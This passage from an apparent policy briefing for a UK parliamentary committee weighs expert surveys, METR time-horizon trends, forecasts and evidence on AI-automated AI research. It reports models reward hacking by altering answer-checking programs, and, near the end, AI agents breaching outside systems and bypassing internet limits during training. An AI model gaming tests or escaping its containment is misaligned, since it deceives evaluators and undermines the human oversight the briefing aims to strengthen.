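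Much smaller or self-selected samples can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. Before the discussion began, their median answer to almost the same question about extinction was about 50%, compared with 5% among researchers in the 2023 survey. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI laboratories, one of whom put the chance of extinction at around half. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes, so the interviews can't show how common such worry is among insiders, though they can explain why an insider is worried.

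In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a far lower bar than performing every task or every occupation. So the result doesn't show that experts' forecasts have moved 15 years earlier since the AI Impacts survey. Over half of the researchers polled thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

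### How good have these forecasts been?

Nobody can yet judge how accurate the forecasts of strong AI itself are, because most of the dates lie in the future. Sarma and colleagues point out that few of the field's forecasts have come due, so there is little evidence on whether events experts give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

A committee can partly check these forecasts against nearer milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to a 2016 survey gave even odds that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models could do so by about 2023. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds by 2028 to several other tasks, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. A committee could ask AISI which of these tasks AI systems can already do, to learn whether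 the researchers behind the 2047 figure have been predicting milestones too early or too late.

Experts lately seem to have erred mostly by underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was doing so substantially. The AI Impacts dates have also repeatedly moved earlier. Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now, so repeated moves in the same direction suggest that they have been reacting to news too slowly.

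That is a reason to lean towards somewhat earlier dates than the surveys give, but not much earlier, because experts can underestimate how fast AI improves on tests without underestimating how soon it can do every job. Older forecasts also give little reason for confidence. BreezyScroll quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who says that expert polls about AI "don't have a good track record", and mentions 2012 research that found experts' long-range predictions about AI no more accurate than other people's.

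Grace is cautious about her own surveys too. The AI Impacts FAQ says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for closer study. She still defends running the surveys, because every policy on AI, including doing nothing, rests on a guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than a minister's unstated one. That seems right, provided the committee uses the surveys to decide what it must be ready for and doesn't plan around a single predicted year.

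### Two claims in the House of Lords

According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Ranger told the Lords on 3 February 2026 that "most experts predict" AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. This would require more than half of experts to choose a date in the same six-year window, which the 2023 survey makes very unlikely. Among researchers who named a year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the middle 70% gave answers from 2030 to 2073, or 7 to 50 years after the survey.

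Lord Ranger gave no source. His dates are close to those in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, where the median expert in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. His dates also include 2042, the latest AI Impacts figure, but AI Impacts published that seven months after he spoke. If he was relying on a survey, he was treating the middle of a wide range of answers as a consensus. It would have been accurate to say that respondents to the largest recent survey, taken together, gave even odds of machines being able to do every task by 2047 and of their being able to do every occupation by 2116, with wide disagreement on both.

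Five days earlier, in Lord Hunt's debate, Lord Strasburger had cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *A pause on superintelligent AI?* (lovkush, 2026) includes his words in its collection of quotes from the debate. His claim is closer to the evidence, but it is not quite right either.

The survey asked about extinction in several ways. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives a median of 5% for the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example. At least half of the respondents therefore answered 5% or less, and 48%, short of a majority, answered 10% or more. Some of the same respondents also received a narrower question, about people losing control of AI and suffering extinction or permanent disempowerment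 as a result. Their median was 10%, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so at least half of them answered 10% or more.

The narrower outcome can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI of any kind, for which the median was again 5%. The higher figure may therefore be partly due to wording or chance. Lord Strasburger also spoke of superintelligence, whereas the questions concerned advanced AI in general. But when he spoke, AI Impacts already had unpublished answers from researchers that would support him. In its survey of December 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more.

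Other speakers used the evidence more loosely. Lord Clement-Jones said that "many experts" expected superintelligence within five to ten years, a claim that almost any survey could support, because "many" has no lower limit. Lord Leong told the Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which was about four years away. Within a minute, Baroness Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years". She had turned a possibility seen by some experts into a general expectation and roughly halved the time, and Lord Leong did not correct her.

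Journalists make similar mistakes. IFLScience reported that researchers' mean estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. The 5% figure was the median, and the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high answers. Either number is a fair summary if the reader knows which it is.

Lord Tarassenko dealt with the uncertainty better in a January speech, available on Parallel Parliament. He offered no date of his own for superintelligence. He told peers that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, thought it was much closer than most did, that the AI scientist Yann LeCun thought it was a long way off, and that Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, fell somewhere in between. Four prominent people are too few to represent expert opinion, but a listener would have learned that experts disagree and roughly why.

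### Questions for a witness who offers a date

A committee can test a forecast without a statistician by asking these questions, which would expose most of the problems above. A serious forecaster should be able to answer them or say plainly why they can't.

- What would a machine have to be able to do on that date, and would your answer change if I asked about every occupation instead of every task?
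- Is that the year of even odds, or the year you think most likely? Does it assume that strong AI will arrive eventually?
- What chance do you give it within five years, and within ten?
- If the figure comes from a survey, who answered, how many declined, and when did they answer?
- How far apart were the middle half of the answers?
- What date would you have given three years ago, and what changed your mind?
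- Which of your shorter-range forecasts have already proved right or wrong?
- What should we expect to see in the next 12 months if you are right, and what would persuade you that you are wrong?
- Do you or your employer gain if we believe you?
- How much would the law you recommend change the probability you have just given us?

Witnesses will find the last question the hardest to answer. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the odds, and none of the surveys asked researchers what effect a law would have.

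## Can measured trends in capability tell it better?

A committee can look at what AI systems have managed so far and extend the trend, instead of asking researchers when strong AI will arrive. The best-known trend comes from METR, an American non-profit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have repeatedly reposted METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The chart is good evidence that AI is improving very quickly at software work, but weaker evidence about strong AI, because nobody knows what length of task, if any, a model would have to complete to qualify.

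### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first pays professionals to do its tasks as quickly as they can, and their average time becomes the length of the task. These people specialise in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then has an AI model attempt each task six times. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which has this form:

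chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the chance is one half, so T is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. For example, if T is 16 hours and b is 0.83, the 80% horizon is about three hours.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

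| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures date from January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When it published the Mythos Preview result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

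### Seven months, four months or 89 days?

Witnesses quote several doubling times for this chart, mostly because they start from different years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The new doubling time was 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023 and 196 days for the whole series. Later estimates from AISI and from forecasters were about four months.

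The speed of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the difference between one skilled person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would shift any forecast date by about five months. If METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time might change too, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

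Multiplying task length by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth up to early 2025 was probably of this easier kind. Even so, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the next nine months, doubling every 3.7 months, or about every 4.3 if the correction took 20% off the later figure. A doubling time of four months therefore looks like a reasonable central estimate, and 89 days looks fast.

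### How long until month-long tasks?

A full-time month is about 167 hours of work, 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so a 16-hour horizon must double 3.4 times to reach it. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the forecast. From an 80% horizon of about three hours, reaching a month takes 5.8 doublings.

| Doubling time | Models it is fitted to | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
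|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Released since 2024 | 10 months (January 2027) | 17 months (August 2027) |
| 4 months | Recent models, later estimates | 14 months (May 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
| 7 months | Released 2019 to early 2025 | 24 months (March 2028) | 41 months (August 2029) |

These dates count from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. "At least 16 hours" is a minimum, so the true dates in the 50% column could be earlier. The 80% column starts from three hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing four hours, and starting from four would make the dates in that column one to three months earlier.

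Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the date by 7 to 17 months, so a committee has to decide how reliable a system must be before it matters. A hospital would want far better than 80%, but a criminal might accept much less, because a failed attack often has few consequences for him and he can try again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. GPT-5 always failed at some tasks, so attempts aren't fully independent, but a 50% horizon still understates what a patient attacker could do.

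### Faster trends in hacking and two full tests

AISI measures cyberattack capability in a similar way, using the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the tasks become about six times as long in a year, instead of about three times. By the time AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, the newest models had exceeded even the faster trend. For a committee worried about attacks on banks and power stations, this trend is more relevant than METR's because it tracks the dangerous ability directly.

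Other tests measure the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. Scores on two of them rose from almost nothing to near the maximum in little more than a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out the rules. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026 and Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day when it used software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory.

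Such jumps show how quickly a claim that "AI can't do this" can go out of date. But the two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had replaced the problem set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A test also can't measure further improvement once a model can solve almost all of it. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release, and they advise governments to keep funding new ones instead of looking for a definitive test.

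### Why a rising line doesn't show that AGI has arrived

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. An employee usually relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the organisation, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new recruit or a freelancer. Its researchers found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. The agents also did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

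The tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The recent acceleration may be limited to even fewer fields. Epoch AI found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and use the results to train the next model.

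METR has begun testing work that requires more judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) states that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI is defined as the ability to do most intellectual tasks, those failures count as much as the successes in programming.

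METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. The top of the curve therefore rests on few examples. Adding more long tasks is expensive, because timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In June METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust.

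Cheating complicates the results further. Models sometimes "reward hack", meaning they get a passing mark without doing the task, for instance by altering the program that checks the answer. Suppose a model passes 30 out of 60 attempts at 16-hour tasks and cheats in 12 of the passes. Its success rate is 50% if the testers count the cheating as success, 30% if they count it as failure and 37.5% if they discard those attempts. METR's reviewers examine suspicious runs and re-score them, but none of these scoring methods is obviously right, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

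The same model can get a different result when the set of tasks changes. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on its first set of tasks and at 3 hours 34 minutes in the January table. If a committee compared an old figure for one model with a new figure for another, part of the apparent progress would come from the change in tasks.

### Marcus, Ord and the evidence from real work

In 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to METR's chart on the grounds that 50% success was an arbitrary standard and that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. A calculator can do multiplication that would take a person all day, while a model may fail at something a child sees at once. The second objection is strong against reading "16 hours" as a general level of ability,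 but weaker against the trend within software tasks, where human time does help predict which ones a model will fail. Fithian found that, except among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/T), where T is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would finish 80% of tasks lasting about five hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. If they do, a doubling time of four months would bring the 99% horizon to 16 hours about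 two years after the 50% horizon. That would delay much of the effect on employment, but not by decades.

Ord also expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. A forum post on the January figures, *METR Time Horizons*, gives one reason for progress to slow. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. A company could quickly multiply its spending on this training while it was a small part of the computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. According to the same post, the current pace nevertheless suggests AGI in about three years.

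METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that since October 2025 the company's capability index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree and think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If they are right, progress could slow when spending slows. METR's horizons should show by the end of 2027 whether Ord's slowdown has begun.

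Naam offers the most direct challenge, because he compares the chart with work that companies gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds that models manage research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

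But the same companies' records show rapid improvement on longer tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it reached 35% in October. Since agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing some kinds of code. So Naam is right that the METR chart exaggerates how much work a company can safely hand over, but his figures don't show that progress has stalled.

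### The AI Futures Project

A forecast of strong AI needs a way to convert these measurements into a date. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the best-known attempt. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over all programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year.

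The group's later forecasts started from an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up. The forecasters extended METR's trend, judged what time horizon an automated coder would need, and then modelled how much AI would speed up further research. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained why Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

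That second change rests on judgement rather than measurement, and at four months per doubling it moves the forecast by about six months. The forecast also relies on progress speeding up. At a steady four months per doubling, an 80% horizon of three hours in March 2026 would not reach a working year of 2,000 hours until spring 2029. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose. They said it was unclear what horizon an automated coder required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, with revenue as another guide.

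In November the group changed its forecasts by much more. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who forecast the earliest dates, had given even odds of the superhuman researcher arriving by about the end of 2028.

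Most of the forecasters' simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's findings, gave February 2027. But their methods are not independent, since several rely on the same company's employees or measurements. In August, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied in November. Either AI had accelerated unexpectedly or METR's estimate was too high, and in both cases there was little reason to trust the model. The group says it published quickly and may have made errors. Even thezvi, who expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

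*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the group's earlier work against events and found that measurable progress through the end of 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. With more data in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75%. At that speed, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2028 instead of 2027. They were grading their own predictions, and being roughly right about programming tests doesn't prove that the later steps will happen. Still, forecasters who were only somewhat too early deserve more attention than the 2047 and 2116 survey dates alone would suggest.

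### Readings to ask for every quarter

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reports but only about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. Sarma and colleagues likewise think annual assessments would be too slow if major new abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend watching several imperfect indicators together. A committee could ask for these:

| Reading | Who could supply it | What should come with it |
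|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% time horizons | METR or AISI | Margins of error, number of tasks over eight hours, treatment of cheating |
| Length of hacking tasks completed | AISI | Results for unreleased models, with and without safeguards |
| Success on real research tasks, by length | AI companies | The same definitions each quarter, and who judged success |
| Scores on tests kept private from developers | AISI or another independent body | Results with standard software and with the developer's own |
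| Work requiring judgement | METR or AISI | Ratings by experts who don't know whether a person or an AI did it |

When the testers change a set of tasks, they should run at least one old model on both versions, so that members can tell progress from a change in the test. The committee should also ask each forecaster for a written prediction for the next quarter and compare it with the result. A doubling time that stayed near four months on new, longer tasks would support the early forecasts, especially if success on real work and judgement also rose. If only the programming scores rose, the results would favour Marcus and Naam.

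The committee can't rely on METR alone, because METR says its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May it had no figures for several recent ones. AISI can test models before release, but only if companies agree. OpenAI has called for a legal duty on AI laboratories to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development, so at least one large developer would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring the information in the third row of the table.

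## Would a clear warning come in time?

Even good quarterly readings help a committee only if they show danger while there is still time to act. People who would wait for visible harm expect the first accidents to be small and public, which would give legislators time to respond before a large one. People who would act early fear that AI could go from harmless to dangerous in one jump, or that the decisive advance could happen unseen inside a company.

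Ordinary improvement can produce a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model's mistakes are independent, it will complete the attack about 12% of the time when it gets each step right 90% of the time, and about 82% of the time when it gets each step right 99% of the time. Testers who measured only single steps would see a modest improvement, even though the full attack would succeed almost seven times as often.

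A warning is useful only if somebody outside the company sees it, people with the power to act believe it, and they still have enough time to act. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, and the systems it helps to build could do serious harm 12 months later. If outsiders need four months to learn what the model can do and another three to convince ministers, ministers have five months left to act. If faster research cuts the 12 months to six and the other delays stay the same, outsiders convince ministers a month after the systems could first do serious harm. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of AISI, said that the speed of the technology relative to governments was what kept her up at night.

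### How AI research by AI could shorten the notice

In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good described how this might happen. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

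GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the modern version of this argument. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced AI. A company that automated their work could run many copies of one system, which might add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies would build better systems, which would be better researchers, and years of progress might take months or less. GovAI acknowledges that some tasks are hard to automate and that research brings diminishing returns, but thinks preliminary evidence suggests this feedback loop could overcome both.

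Simple arithmetic shows how much each of these frictions matters. If AI did part of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the people would set the pace:

| Share of the work automated | Fastest possible pace | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 9 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 99% | 100 times | 4 days |

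Most of the acceleration comes at the very end. A committee that waited for AI progress to speed up dramatically might not see that happen until people were doing only a tenth of the work, and by then a year's progress could take less time than a parliamentary recess. The actual speedup would be smaller, because experiments need chips and some take weeks to run however clever the researcher is.

The loop keeps going by itself only if returns to research diminish slowly enough. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches a physical limit such as the supply of chips. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third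 27, so the loop slows down even though AI is doing all the research. The dispute is largely about how much more work each doubling needs, and nobody has a good measurement of this for AI research as a whole.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, dismisses the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself as "nonsense". In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* he argues that a system would also have to improve its own hardware and training and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Experiments have so far produced modest gains. A system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds trying ways to train a medium-sized language model and raised the model's test scores slightly. Bentley's objection is a good argument against an explosion in AI capabilities within days. It is less reassuring for a legislature, which would struggle to keep up even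 if people still built the chips and progress only tripled in speed.

Witnesses may also mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". Some companies use the term whenever AI contributes to improving a model, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), while others mean a process that needs no people. The second kind hasn't begun, but John Thickstun of Cornell University points out in the article that the first began years ago, because researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

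### What the companies' own figures show

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measurements. Its model Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. To count as leading, Claude must be able to complete most of a task from a general instruction, with a person still supervising. This rise is very fast, but it measures who does the work, not how quickly AI improves. Anthropic also used its own models to do the rating.

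The company's other figures get smaller the closer they come to measuring actual progress. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, the typical answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company warned that these numbers probably overstate the gain. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up to 1.9 times its earlier pace, and it attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI's help, with what it called substantial uncertainty. If those figures are right, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

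If a 1.7-fold speedup lasted, five years' progress would take about three. But outsiders can't check the figure. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and faster progress appeals to investors. The economists Naam cites would attribute more of the speedup to spending. AISI could settle part of the argument by reading the full report in confidence and telling a committee whether the redacted pages support the estimate.

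Evidence on open-ended research is mixed. Business Standard describes an Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week, while a group of AI agents came close to solving the problem. However, people had chosen the problem for the agents, which worked for more than 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers. In the case studies that Narayanan and Kapoor's side cites, expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. These results suggest that AI can already do a lot of research on a well-chosen question but is much weaker at producing finished work that other researchers accept.

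The Anthropic experiment also weakens the case for alarm somewhat, because its subject was safety. If AI can speed up research on controlling AI, safety work could keep up with faster AI development. It would still be hard to know whether an AI-designed safeguard worked, and the people checking it would have less time.

In a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, 23 thought that an intelligence explosion could follow once AI does AI research, and 20 called the danger "severe and urgent", according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). But the 23 agreed only that an explosion was possible, and 25 people is a small sample. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University researchers held in July 2025, records disagreement among experts over how far the automation could go.

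### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), raised the issue with Andy Burnham in a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The government published it on its website the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The letter matters because AISI sees more of the leading models than any parliament does and does not need to attract investors.

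Some of AISI's main claims are better supported than others. One, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, is that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI is in a good position to say this because it has spent three years testing models and their safeguards. The claim is also modest, since it leaves open whether existing techniques would fail.

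The directors also claim, relying on the developers, that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. The business magazine Inc. Russia, which gives the most detailed account of the letter, lists the Anthropic figures and adds that AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of that company's research work. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding share awards.

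These numbers show that the companies rely heavily on AI, but six days of agents' work may not be worth six days of a researcher's, because the total includes time agents spend on wrong approaches and on repeating experiments nobody needed. De Zoete and Burnikell concede that much of their evidence comes from developers' internal assessments, and that they don't know when AI progress will accelerate or by how much. Shortages of chips and training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

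The most original part of the letter is its argument about partial automation, which doesn't depend on an explosion. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. Any mistake those systems miss can then affect the next generation of models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, adds that each generation shapes the next more as AI does more of the work. Mistakes could be passed on this way at close to today's level of automation, so a committee could already ask companies what proportion of AI-written changes to a model's training a person reads before they are used.

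AISI had sounded calmer in December 2025, when it reported that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The House of Lords Library cites this finding alongside experts' disagreement about when, if ever, losing control will become a significant risk. By November 2026 AISI's directors thought that full recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", but they still believed only tentatively that AI's abilities might outrun people's control of them. Legislators who want certainty will find the letter unsatisfying, but a warning that offered it might well have come too late.

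### Models that outsiders have not seen

De Zoete and Burnikell also warn that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Public tests therefore lag behind companies' strongest models. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a company whose internal models are six months ahead of its public ones can complete tasks almost three times as long with them.

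AISI narrows that gap when it gets early access to models, but access depends on goodwill. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute in the same period. AISI said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Later reports claimed that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

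The minister Kanishka Narayan has since said that AISI is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British committee should take that as a caution, because a decision in Washington could cost AISI, its best source of early warning, its access to the leading models. The equivalent US body gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press.

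### The incidents of July to September 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the idea that harm would start small and visible. AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training reached external computer systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's August 2026 investigation. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic had found similar breaches in tests going back to April.

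In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* reports that the research group Transluce had identified such cases, in which agents used "aggressive techniques" to get data that was already public. In another incident, an agent got round limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

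| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
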